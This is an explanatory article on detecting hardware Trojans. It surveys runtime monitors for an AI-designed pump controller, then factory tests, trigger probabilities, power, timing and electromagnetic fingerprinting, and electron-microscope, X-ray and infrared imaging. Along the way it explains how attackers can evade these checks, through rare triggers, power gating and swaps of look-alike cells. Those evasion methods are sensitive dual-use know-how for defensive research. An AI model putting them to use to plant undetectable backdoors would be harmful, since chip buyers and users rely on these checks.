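For the tank, the monitor could read the level once a minute. At 180 cm or below, the AI-designed controller could run the pump in any way until the next reading. Above 180 cm, the monitor would switch the pump off. The pump can add at most 16 cm in a minute, so the level would never pass 196 cm, even with the outlet blocked. This arrangement doesn't need a certificate from the designer or the assumption about outflow. It still needs a sensor that reports the true level, a pump that stops when switched off, and no overlooked pipe adding water to the tank.

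Switching off is easy for a tank but can be disastrous for other machines. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car needs a backup controller that can bring it safely to a stop if it loses its main one on the road. Engineers normally have to verify the backup in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes that requirement by checking safety while the system runs. As Ammann describes this approach, the monitor checks a couple of steps ahead and switches to the backup while recovery is still possible.

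Monitoring is useful when a guarantee depends on conditions, because a monitor can test them. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee applies only to an unconditional one. If the level rises when the pump is adding 3 cm a minute and the outlet should be removing at least 4, something in the model is wrong. This test would reveal the blocked outlet but not the sensor that always reads 40 cm low, because its readings would still change at the expected rate. Detecting that fault takes a second, independent sensor.

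The monitor should also not share a chip with the controller, since one Trojan could then disable both. Its task is often basic enough for much simpler hardware. In the tank, a float switch that cuts power to the pump would be enough, and it needs no chip.

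## Do tests and measurements of finished chips reveal hidden circuits?

The proofs described so far apply to files or models, so they can't reveal a circuit that the foundry adds during manufacturing to leak a key. Opening a chip to photograph it destroys it, so for chips that will go into service, a buyer can either feed in signals and check the answers or measure physical effects such as power use.

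### What a factory test looks for

A tester can directly access only a chip's pins, but most of the logic sits between registers inside the chip. Scan chains give the tester access to these registers by linking them into long strings in test mode. The tester shifts in a pattern one bit at a time, runs the chip for one clock cycle, then shifts out the results and compares them with the expected values.

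Engineers choose the patterns using a model of what can go wrong. The traditional one is the stuck-at fault model, which assumes that a defect leaves one wire permanently at 0 or 1. A circuit with a million wires has two million possible faults under this model. Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) software looks for a pattern to detect each one. For a wire that might be stuck at 0, it looks for a pattern that should set the wire to 1 and that makes the fault change the value at a register or pin the tester can read. The coverage of a test set is the share of the listed faults that it detects.

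Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) point out in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* that the fault list comes from the intended netlist. Coverage of 99% therefore means 99% of the faults in the circuit that the buyer ordered. In the clean encryption block, an output bit *f* carries the encrypted bit *n*, and two patterns test it, one with *n* = 1 and one with *n* = 0. On the tampered chip, *f* carries a key bit instead whenever the trigger register *t* holds a 1. But *t* stays at 0 during both patterns, so *f* is right both times and the software counts the wire as fully covered. The attacker would leave *t* out of the scan chain, because an extra register would make the chain one bit too long and the tester would notice at once.

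Many chips can also test themselves when they power up. Built-in self-test generates pseudo-random patterns on the chip and compresses the responses into a short signature, typically 32 bits long. A faulty circuit has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of producing the correct signature by accident. But an attacker who knows the patterns can simulate variations of a Trojan until one gives the correct signature, which takes a few billion attempts on average. Dubrova and colleagues suggest making the patterns depend on a key that the buyer programs into the chip after manufacture. The attacker then can't work out in advance which variation will pass, although the test will still miss any Trojan whose trigger the patterns don't activate.

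### The odds of hitting a trigger

At a billion random tests a second, setting off the 64-bit trigger would take about 585 years on average. Each bit that the attacker removes from the trigger halves the average wait, so a 32-bit trigger would take only about four seconds.

A billion tests a second is an optimistic assumption. If each pattern must pass through a scan chain of 1,000 registers at 100 million bits a second, the tester can apply only 100,000 patterns a second, and even the 32-bit trigger takes about 12 hours. Google's Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) write in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that manufacturers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical. Five minutes at that speed is enough for a trigger of about 25 bits.

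Testers can improve their odds of triggering a hidden circuit by aiming for rare signal values. An attacker wants a trigger that ordinary use won't set off, and can easily build one by combining several internal signals that seldom take a certain value. The best-known method of this kind, *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009), makes each rare value occur many times, in the hope that the right combination will occur along the way. It simulates the clean netlist on 100,000 random input patterns to find the rare values. It then flips the bits of each pattern one at a time, keeping a flip if it produces more rare values at once, until every rare value has occurred at least *N* times.

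If a trigger needs *q* independent signals with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*q*, the expected number of activations is:

*S* = *c* × *N* × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*_*q*

Here *c* is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. With *c* = 1, *N* = 1,000 and every probability equal to 0.2, a two-signal trigger should fire 200 times, a four-signal trigger eight times, and an eight-signal trigger 0.013 times.

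The table gives the averages for eight simulated benchmark circuits with up to 6,500 nodes. A Trojan counts as detected only if its effect also reaches an output or a scan register.

| Test patterns | Two-signal triggers activated | Two-signal Trojans detected | Four-signal triggers activated | Four-signal Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at patterns from ATPG | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
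| 100,000 random patterns | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO needed about 85% fewer patterns than the random set. The stuck-at patterns did worst, probably in part because ATPG software keeps its test sets short. But the Trojans were easy to trigger, because Chakraborty and colleagues counted a value as rare if it occurred up to 20% of the time. Four independent signals at that limit all take their rare values at once in one of every 625 tests on average.

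Larger circuits are much harder to test. *DETERRENT* (2022) cites a trigger coverage of 0.2% for MERO on a MIPS processor. One successor, TARMAC, looks for large groups of rare values that can occur together and generates patterns for whole groups. It beat MERO by a factor of 71 on average. TGRL and DETERRENT itself use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error.

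None of this helps with the 64-bit trigger. Its inputs are ordinary data bits that are 1 about half the time, so MERO wouldn't treat them as rare. Even if it did, the formula would still give about 10^-16 expected activations.

### Defects that pass the factory tests

Accidental defects give some idea of how thorough factory tests are, because nobody designed the defects to evade testing. Mitra and colleagues estimate that around 5,000 per million of Google's data-centre chips pass these tests but prove defective during their lifetime, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but its output is wrong. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better.

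Facebook, now Meta, began investigating the problem in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company had found hundreds of processors with repeatable errors of this kind. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts Meta's rate at about one affected machine in 1,000, close to Google's figure, although a machine can contain several chips. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021), from Google, describes processor cores whose errors depend so closely on the instructions they run that a small change to a program can make the cores much more or less reliable.

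Mitra and colleagues found that a processor known to be defective typically produced one incorrect output in about seven weeks of continuous checking. On one platform, a few days of testing before the machines went into service caught only 12% of the defective ones.

The errors are also hard to spot in the output. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which came out of work with the chipmaker NVIDIA, simulated stuck-at faults in a data-centre graphics processor running 63 small programs. Only about 1% of the silent corruptions were infinities or "not a number" values, which software can easily flag.

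Some of these chips went bad after they left the factory. Of those that Google sent back for analysis, 29% had passed the vendor's tests when new but now failed them. For another 28%, the analysis exposed a gap in the tests, and for 36% the vendor couldn't reproduce the fault.

Mitra and colleagues also cite an estimate that, for one common class of defects, over 90% of detections happen because a test pattern exposes some misbehaviour other than the fault it targeted. Accidental defects often disturb a circuit in several ways, so these chance detections are common. A Trojan with a 64-bit trigger leaves every output correct until the exact value arrives, so patterns without that value have no misbehaviour to expose. If thousands of chips with accidental faults pass the factory tests, passing is very weak evidence that a chip has no deliberate fault.

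### Measuring power instead of waiting for the trigger

A dormant Trojan still draws a little power, because its transistors leak current and some of them switch as they check passing data for the trigger. Agrawal and colleagues' *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007) introduced a way to use this. Testers measure the power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions of a few chips, then take those chips apart to confirm that they are clean. The measurements become a fingerprint, and statistical tests compare the remaining chips with it. In simulations of power use, the method could detect Trojans roughly 0.1% to 0.01% of the size of the main circuit.

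In the running example, comparing 64 bits with a fixed value takes 63 two-input AND gates, some inverters and a register, or about 500 transistors. That is 0.5% of a block with 100,000 transistors, well above the limit, but only 0.00005% of a chip with a billion transistors, 200 times below the limit.

Real measurements have two sources of error, and taking more readings reduces only one, random noise. Suppose a chip draws 1,000 milliwatts (mW) and a Trojan adds 0.1 mW. Each reading contains 10 mW of random noise, a hundred times what the Trojan adds. Averaging *n* readings divides the noise by the square root of *n*, so averaging a million readings reduces it to 0.01 mW, a tenth of what the Trojan adds.

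But because of process variation, clean chips also differ from one another, here by a standard deviation of 50 mW. The spread of the averaged readings across clean chips is then:

√(50² + 10²/*n*) mW

The standard deviation of measured power across chips is 51 mW with one reading per chip and still 50 mW with a million. A chip that draws 30 mW more than usual does so in every reading, so averaging its readings doesn't remove the difference. Averaging over many chips would help in principle, but to detect a 0.1 mW difference at three standard errors, the buyer would need about 4.5 million clean chips and 4.5 million infected ones, and would have to know which were which.

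One way around this is to compare parts of the same chip with each other. In *Self-Referencing*, Du, Narasimhan and colleagues divide a design into blocks, activate them one at a time and compare their currents. Suppose two neighbouring blocks each draw 10 mW on a typical chip. On a chip that draws 5% more power, both draw 10.5 mW, so their difference is still zero. If one block contains the 0.1 mW Trojan, the two differ by about 1% on either chip. In simulations and FPGA measurements that included a processor of about 100,000 transistors, Du and colleagues report finding Trojans that took up less than 0.01% of the area. The method needs blocks that a tester can activate separately, which is easy for an adder and a multiplier but harder for tightly interconnected control logic. Testers also still need known clean chips or simulation to set the threshold for a suspicious difference.

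Test patterns can also make a Trojan's power use stand out. *MERS* adapts the MERO idea by choosing patterns that make rare signals switch often. This can cause enough activity in the Trojan to reveal it, even if the patterns never complete its trigger.

An attacker can respond by reducing the Trojan's measurable effects on the chip. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a Trojan that uses power gating, a standard technique for cutting power to idle circuitry, and showed that it could escape advanced fingerprinting while dormant. The circuitry that detects the trigger must stay powered, but it can be small.

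### Timing, radio and sensors on the chip

A Trojan also slows signals slightly, because any gate attached to a wire adds electrical load. A tester can measure the delay by raising the clock speed until the result no longer arrives in time. *A comprehensive survey of physical and logic testing techniques* (Mukherjee, Rajendran and Chakraborty, 2022) describes an on-chip timer that resolves about 25 trillionths of a second. Some methods use only the order of the delays. If path A is faster than path B in the design but slower on the chip, something may be attached to A. Short paths are the most revealing because the extra load is a larger share of their delay, but they are also the hardest to time.

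Electromagnetic probes pick up the currents in one part of the chip at a time, so there is less background signal to obscure a Trojan. A related method, backscattering, sends a radio signal at the chip and records the reflection, which depends on the circuits' electrical state as well as their activity. Mukherjee and colleagues report an experiment in which a detector was trained on a clean design on one FPGA board and then tested on nine other boards. It detected three dormant Trojans with no false alarms. This is better evidence than most in the field because the test boards were different from the training board, but ten boards are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low enough for screening thousands of chips.

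Designers can also build sensors into the chip, such as ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates around which a signal circulates at a speed that depends on the local supply voltage. Extra logic nearby lowers the voltage and slows the signal. Pintur developed a statistical test for a network of these loops on a 28-nanometre (nm) process. In a trial with a benchmark Trojan, the test correctly classified every device as clean or infected.

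But the foundry also makes the sensors, and Dubrova and colleagues warn that it could alter detection circuitry to stop it from reacting. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) argues for external measurements that work on chips from any vendor and cost less than detailed imaging. These measurements are somewhat less sensitive, but the buyer controls the instrument.

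### Doing without a golden chip

Most of these methods compare the suspect chip with a golden chip, one known to be clean, and Mukherjee and colleagues explain why that is hard to get. Reverse-engineering a chip to confirm that it is clean is slow and expensive, and doesn't show that the rest of the batch is clean. A trusted foundry could make a few golden copies, but the buyer may not have access to one. If the buyer had access to a trusted foundry with the same process, it could make all the chips there. Copies made with a different process would differ electrically from the suspect chips. The last option is to simulate the whole chip with its package, but an accurate simulation is difficult to build.

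Some researchers therefore look for groups in the measurements. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, do this with electromagnetic readings and a statistical score that improves with a closer fit but worsens with extra groups. If two groups describe the readings much better than one, the chip has probably behaved in two ways. In tests on AES encryption designs with four Trojans, the readings with an active Trojan separated clearly from the clean ones. But the Trojan has to activate during the measurements, so this method misses a Trojan with the 64-bit trigger, just as ordinary testing does.

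Grouping can also work across a batch of chips. Chips in the same group presumably share a design, so the buyer can open one from each group and compare it with the layout. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) note in *Trojan Awakener* that clustering alone fails if every device is infected, because the chips don't differ. Opening a chip from each group exposes the Trojan even then, if the inspection recognises it.

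### Laser and magnetic images of a working chip

A dormant Trojan is hard to find because it does so little. Krachenfels and colleagues use laser logic state imaging, which works even while the Trojan is inactive. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the chip. The tester stops the clock and makes the supply voltage rise and fall about 80,000 times a second. This changes how the transistors reflect the laser, and those that are on respond differently from those that are off. Scanning the laser across the chip produces a map of the logic, including parts that may never have switched.

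The team tested three FPGAs and could see a change of a few bits in a single lookup table, the small memory that an FPGA uses in place of a gate. They could also see a signal taking a different route. On one of the FPGAs, they loaded a benchmark Trojan with six added gates and another with a 15-state counter, and both were clearly visible. Two images of the same clean design showed no clear difference.

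This is the most convincing method here for detecting a dormant Trojan, but it has practical limits. The tester needs a reference image of the clean design, taken with the clock stopped in the same cycle. The team also had to remove capacitors from the circuit boards to make the voltage vary enough. The laser spot was about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide, and a spot that size covers more than 100 transistors on a leading-edge chip. For custom chips, Krachenfels and colleagues only discuss comparing the image with the layout, and they expect this to miss some changes confined to the metal wiring.

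Magnetic imaging maps currents instead. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) removed part of a chip's package and placed a thin diamond on the chip. Under green light, flaws in the diamond's crystal glow red, and their response to microwaves depends on the local magnetic field. This lets a camera record the currents across a 4 mm square at once, with each pixel covering about 6 micrometres. One image takes one to five minutes. A neural network condenses each image into a few numbers, and a clustering program groups the results without labels for which circuit each image shows.

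The smallest trigger the method could detect took up 0.5% of the logic, the same share as the 500-transistor trigger in a block of 100,000 transistors. For the larger triggers, the method missed about 10% of the Trojan images and raised false alarms on 2.4% of the clean ones. Across triggers of all sizes, it missed 37% of the Trojan images. A buyer can take more images of a suspicious chip, but they won't reveal a trigger too small to change the currents noticeably.

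*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a way for a trusted die to check an untrusted neighbour in the same package without laboratory equipment. A circuit on the trusted die senses the neighbour's electrical impedance. In one experiment, the method distinguished a clean AES block from a version with a Trojan that leaked the key through power use, using 500 recordings of each.

The table shows what each team tested.

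| Method | Device | Trojan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backscattering, reported by Mukherjee and colleagues | Ten FPGA boards | Three dormant designs | All detected, no false alarms |
| Laser imaging, Krachenfels and colleagues | Three FPGAs, 20 and 28 nm | Down to a few bits in one lookup table | Visible in the difference between images |
| Magnetic imaging, Ashok and colleagues | FPGA | Triggers from 0.5% of the logic | 37% of Trojan images missed, 1.6% false alarms |
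| Impedance sensing, *ChipletQuake* | Two dies in one FPGA package | Key leak through power use | Versions distinguishable |
| Ring oscillators, Pintur | 28 nm devices | One benchmark Trojan | All devices classified correctly |
| Electromagnetic clustering, Tahghigh and Salmani | AES-128 designs | Four triggered designs | Active Trojans clearly separated |

Most of the experiments in the table used FPGAs because researchers can load a new Trojan onto one in minutes, while making a custom chip takes months and costs a lot of money. Krachenfels and colleagues wanted to catch an attacker who reprograms an FPGA after delivery, so the FPGA was their real target. Ashok and colleagues used an FPGA as a substitute for a custom chip from an untrusted foundry.

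Testing on FPGAs instead of custom chips can make a detection method look better than it is. When a single FPGA serves as both the clean chip and the infected one, as in *ChipletQuake*, the comparison excludes process variation, which is what limits these measurements in practice. An FPGA also needs a whole lookup table and its switches to implement one gate, so a small Trojan leaves a larger physical trace than it would in custom silicon. Ashok and colleagues expect a partly opposite effect, because spare logic in an FPGA leaks current whether or not a Trojan occupies it, while extra gates in a custom chip add leakage. Deciding which effect is larger would take a blind trial on a large batch of custom chips, some of them with Trojans that the testers had never seen.

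## Can microscope or X-ray images show that a chip matches its layout?

An image shows a hidden circuit whether or not the circuit is active, so a checker with a microscope doesn't have to guess the 64-bit trigger or detect a tiny current in noisy measurements. But the checker has to compare millions of cells with the layout file, and taking the sharpest images usually destroys the chip.

### Comparing every cell with the layout

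In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this approach on four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. A chip's transistors lie beneath its wiring, so the team worked from the back. They thinned the silicon by milling and then with an etching liquid, until a scanning electron microscope could image the undersides of the cells. The microscope covers only a small patch at a time, and software stitched together 4,225 images of the 65 nm chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

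The layout file lists the type and position of every standard cell. The team mirrored these positions because the pictures show the chip from behind. They also corrected a slight distortion from the stitching. A program then cut out the picture of each cell and checked it against the type in the file.

The check relies heavily on vias, the vertical connections between layers, which show up as bright dots. Designers pack unused space with filler cells that contain no logic, so vias where the layout file lists filler suggest that somebody added a gate. To find replaced cells, the program compares each cell with another of the same listed type on the same chip, so the buyer needs the layout but not a golden chip.

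Nobody could add Trojans to the finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, changed their layout files instead. For example, if the layout file lists a real gate as filler, the gate on the chip looks as if the foundry had added it. Moos made ten changes per chip at random positions, and colleagues looked for them without knowing what or where they were.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
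|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the comparison | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area of the image | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum puts the total number of cells at more than 1.5 million, while the counts in the team's slides add up to 3.4 million. By either count, fewer than one cell in 2,500 raised a false alarm. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair could cover a whole row of cells. Imaging a second chip should eliminate most of the false alarms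 from dust and debris, because dust rarely lands on the same cell on both chips.

To add the key leak, a foundry would have to fit more than 60 gates for the trigger alone into space that the layout lists as filler. The team found all 16 of the added cells in the test, so dozens of them on one chip would be very hard to miss.

However, the images show the cells but not the metal wiring above them, so an attacker who only rerouted a few wires would escape detection. Photographing the wiring requires removing it one layer at a time, which is slower and more likely to ruin the sample. The test was also easier in one respect than detecting a real attack, because Moos picked the changes at random, while an attacker would pick replacements that are hard to see.

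### Cells that look alike

It wasn't clear why the 28 nm chip had been so difficult. If the cause was poor images, a better microscope would solve the problem, though Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the medical technology trade fair COMPAMED that this would be a "multi-million dollar investment". But if different cells look the same from behind, a better microscope wouldn't help. Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the first study, reanalysed the published images to find out.

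They began by building a clean picture of each cell type. They lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. To compare two types, they laid one pattern of vias over the other and shifted it to get the best fit. A via counts as matched if it lies within half the process's minimum feature spacing of a via in the other cell. The similarity score is then:

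score = number of matched vias ÷ number of vias in both cells

In one example, two OR gates had 16 vias in total and 12 matched, for a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. The team compared only cells with the same width and different functions, because an attacker could usefully swap these without disturbing neighbouring cells.

| Process | Average score | Pairs with a score of 1 | What the closest pair does |
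|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and its opposite, XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 (highest 0.97) | XOR and XNOR |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Inverter and buffer |

Most of these pairs are logical opposites. For example, an inverter flips a signal and a buffer passes it on unchanged, but seen from the back of the chip they can have the same vias in the same places. Better images would help, but they wouldn't make every pair distinguishable. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as cells shrink. That is plausible, but they had only one cell library for each process, and the 40 nm library had fewer very similar pairs than the older 65 and 90 nm ones. Four libraries aren't enough to separate the effect of cell size from the effect of the designers' habits.

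The team also built a better detector, which checks whether some other cell type fits the image clearly better than the type in the layout file. The original detector checked whether a cell looked different from its reference picture. Dust tends to worsen the fit with every type equally, so it should cause fewer false alarms with the new detector.

In the original test, the new detector found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. But they rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the program misidentified bright specks as vias. The older method works better on such images, so the researchers recommend using both. Even the 28 nm chip took only about a day to process on a laptop, plus two to four hours of manual review.

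The detector got a perfect score on the original test, but when the team tried it on the most similar pairs of cells, it missed most swaps within the five matching pairs at 28 nm. The team also designed, but didn't manufacture, a processor backdoor that needed only two or three swaps of similar cells to disable a basic security protection. Because the protection was permanently off, a test program that tried something forbidden would have exposed the change. Making the backdoor activate only on a trigger would have required replacing many more cells, giving an inspector more chances to find one that doesn't match.

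Designers can remedy this by telling their synthesis software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five pairs at 28 nm. On the test processor, this increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%, and worsened timing by 0.047%. The foundry would still have the nine types in its library, but the design would no longer contain a cell that one of them could imitate, so any swap would be visible. Each library needs to be checked only once. The buyer has to ask for the exclusion before the layout is finished, and it doesn't protect against changes in doping, which leave the vias where they are.

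### How many chips to open

If an attacker has altered a share *f* of a large batch and the inspector opens *n* randomly chosen chips, the chance that at least one of them is an altered chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are altered, an inspector who opens 50 has about a 40% chance of opening at least one altered chip, and one who opens 300 has about a 95% chance. If the attacker altered only one chip in a thousand, opening 300 would give a 26% chance, and the inspector would need to open about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

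These figures assume that the inspection always recognises altered chips. If it recognised only half of them, the 95% would fall to 78%. Imaging the 28 nm chip took 36 hours, and at that rate 300 chips would take one microscope 450 days.

A change to a mask appears on every chip made with it, so opening one or two chips may be enough to find the change. Altering only a small share of a batch is harder for an attacker than altering all of it. To alter 1%, the attacker would need a second set of masks, which can cost millions of dollars for an advanced process, or would have to secretly add chips from elsewhere.

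An attacker targeting one particular person or machine would slip in a single altered chip. If a batch of 10,000 contains one such chip, opening 300 gives a 3% chance of finding it. Inspecting more chips helps little, because the chip that goes into the target's machine is always one that nobody opened. Protecting that machine requires a method that leaves the chip working.

### X-rays

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so they can show the wiring as well as the transistors without removing any layers. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which a narrow beam scans the sample in overlapping spots while a detector records how the X-rays scatter. A computer then calculates what structure would scatter them that way. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. The beam has to be intense and highly ordered, like a laser beam, so the best work is done at synchrotrons,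 large ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce X-rays.

In 2017, researchers at the Swiss Light Source imaged part of an Intel chip at a resolution of 15 nm. The region was about 10 micrometres across, according to *SLS-2*, a paper on upgrading the synchrotron. In 2024 the group reached 4 nm, which is sharp enough to show individual transistors in a 7 nm commercial chip. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes this resolution as the finest yet for this kind of image. Collecting the data took 40 hours, but Laura Fattaruso reported in Physics Today that the upgraded synchrotron could in theory do the same in about one hour.

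These images cover very little of a chip. The experiment in *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) took 12.5 hours at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago to scan a 25 by 93 micrometre piece of a 16 nm chip. At that rate, a square millimetre would take about 223 days. The paper's main aim is to use a neural network to get a usable image from fewer measurements. That is risky for security work, because a network that has learned what chips normally look like might fill a gap with ordinary circuitry where the real chip has a Trojan.

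The method is also not fully non-destructive. The X-rays have to cross the sample from many directions, so researchers usually cut out a small piece. A variant called laminography sends the beam through at a slant, so the chip can stay flat. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used it on a 16 nm chip with an instrument that can resolve 19 nm. But the slanted beam misses some depth information, which makes it harder to tell which layer a feature belongs to. Intense X-rays can also damage transistors, so a chip that is still intact after a scan might no longer work properly.

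A buyer who can't get time at a synchrotron has fewer options. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) says that commercial X-ray scanners typically resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre, which is too coarse for most wiring. The team built a sharper instrument at NIST, the US standards institute, by placing a thin layer of platinum on the sample inside an electron microscope. The electron beam hits the platinum and produces X-rays less than 10 micrometres from the circuit, so the circuit's shadow on the detector is magnified about 25,000 times.

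The instrument resolved details of 75–80 nm on a chip made with a 130 nm process, enough to show wires 160 nm wide. It scanned an area of about 25 by 10 micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with 240 hours using the previous detector, and the team estimates that a scan of under two hours would have given a similar image. The team had to thin the chip to six layers of circuitry and a thin layer of silicon, which left it unusable.

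### Infrared light through the back

Infrared inspection is the only imaging method here that an ordinary owner could realistically use on a chip without ruining it. Like the laser imaging of working chips, it images the chip through the back of the silicon, which is exposed in many packages. In 2023 Andrew Huang, who had argued that users should be able to inspect their own hardware, proposed photographing chips this way after they are mounted on their circuit boards. The owner can repeat the check at any time, which leaves less time between inspecting a chip and using it.

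Infrared imaging has limited resolution. *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging* (Adato, Uyar and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a good ordinary lens resolves about 750 nm at a wavelength of one micrometre. Special lenses that touch the silicon reach 100–150 nm but see only a small area at a time. Even on a 45 nm chip, the narrowest wires are about 65 nm wide, too narrow for either kind of lens to resolve. An infrared photograph can still confirm that the chip is the right size and that its memories and other large blocks are in the right places. This would expose a completely different die, but probably not a few dozen extra gates.

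To get around the limit, Adato and colleagues propose identifying gates from coarse images. A whole gate is about a micrometre across, and the shape of its metal affects which wavelengths it reflects most strongly. Five coarse images with different wavelengths and polarisations might therefore be enough to tell which gate is where. Taking them for a square centimetre would take a few minutes, whereas recording every detail with a scanning microscope would take between several hours and tens of days.

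This worked with nearly 90% accuracy in simulations of six types of gate. On a block of a million gates, 90% accuracy would mean 100,000 mistakes, so the method couldn't pick out a single swapped cell. It might still detect a large area of logic where the layout shows filler. Designers could make cell types easier to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to build tiny optical markers into cells so that each type stands out under infrared light.

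### What an AI accelerator would take

All these experiments covered at most a few square millimetres, but the chips that run large AI models are among the largest made. The table scales each measured rate for a single instrument up to a die of 800 mm², which is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

| Method | Rate in the experiment | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
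| Electron microscope, cells only | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours (28 nm chip) | 3.4 years |
| Synchrotron X-rays | 0.0023 mm² in 12.5 hours (16 nm chip) | 490 years |
| Laboratory X-rays | 0.00025 mm² in 10 hours (130 nm chip) | 3,700 years |
| Coarse infrared images | 100 mm² in 2–3 minutes (calculated) | About 20 minutes |

The electron microscope is the only method in the table that comes close to being both sharp and fast enough. The estimate of 3.4 years is optimistic, because an accelerator's cells are much smaller than those of a 28 nm chip. If imaging them required pixels a third as wide, the scan would take nine times as long, or about 31 years. A laboratory with 30 microscopes could finish in about a year if it could divide the die among them. Synchrotron scans would take about 12 years even if they became 40 times faster. That is roughly the increase in usable X-rays that *SLS-2* projects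 from the Swiss upgrade.

Checking false alarms would be a small part of the total effort. At the improved detector's rate for the 28 nm chip, an 800 mm² die would produce about 76,000 of them, which would take one person about 210 hours at ten seconds each.

A buyer with less time could image only the blocks that matter most. Imaging ten square millimetres around the encryption block would take about 16 days at the 28 nm rate. This would find extra gates in or next to the block, but not a Trojan elsewhere on the die.

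Public research is also several generations behind the factories. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 publications on recovering circuits from hardware. Among the chip studies that specified a manufacturing process, most covered 180 to 28 nm. Only four covered FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that arrived around 2012, and none covered the gate-all-around transistors that began to replace them around 2022. Government laboratories and specialised companies may well be further ahead, since they do most of the practical work and publish little of it.

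The newest chips may also be harder to image from the back. Some processes, including Intel's 18A, put the power wiring there, where older chips have only silicon. Metal blocks infrared light, so this wiring would hide the transistors from Huang's camera and from the lasers that map the logic of a working chip. A laboratory using an electron microscope would have to remove the rear wiring before photographing the cells, and any mistake could damage them. X-rays would still pass through, but analysts would have to separate two sets of wiring in the images instead of one.

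### Recovering a circuit without a layout

A buyer without the layout can still try to recover the netlist from the chip and then work out what the netlist does.

Karadağ and colleagues describe the usual steps. A laboratory dissolves the package in acid and often cuts straight through one chip to learn how thick each layer is and what it contains. It then removes the layers of another chip one at a time by etching, polishing or firing ions at them, and photographs each layer. Software stitches the pictures together, lines up the layers, and identifies the wires, vias and cells. Following the wires from cell to cell gives the netlist.

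An error at any stage carries over into the next. A speck of dust can hide a via, uneven polishing can erase a wire, and two wires that blur together appear as a short circuit in the netlist. Programs that learn to read one chip do worse on another because materials and image quality differ. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect result requires several copies of the chip, and that people will still have to correct the software's output. Many of these mistakes show up as mismatches that someone can recheck when the result is compared with a known layout, but without a layout nothing marks them as mistakes.

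Interpreting it is a separate problem, because the netlist consists of many gates with no names or explanations. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes how researchers have moved from studying such circuits by hand to using graph theory and machine learning.

A public puzzle gave some idea of how hard this part is. In *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC?* (August 2026), the trading firm Jane Street published the layout of a small custom chip without a netlist or signal names, and asked readers to work out what the chip did and find an input it would accept. Jane Street let them use AI to write scripts but asked them not to give the puzzle files directly to an AI tool.

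Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle* reports entries from about 400 people or teams across more than 30 countries, including high school students and retirees. The chip checks solutions to a logic puzzle in which the player places stars on an 11-by-11 grid. It reads one square per clock cycle, counts the stars in every row, column and region, and checks that no two stars touch. Most solvers extracted the netlist with free layout tools, then used a solver program to find a valid grid.

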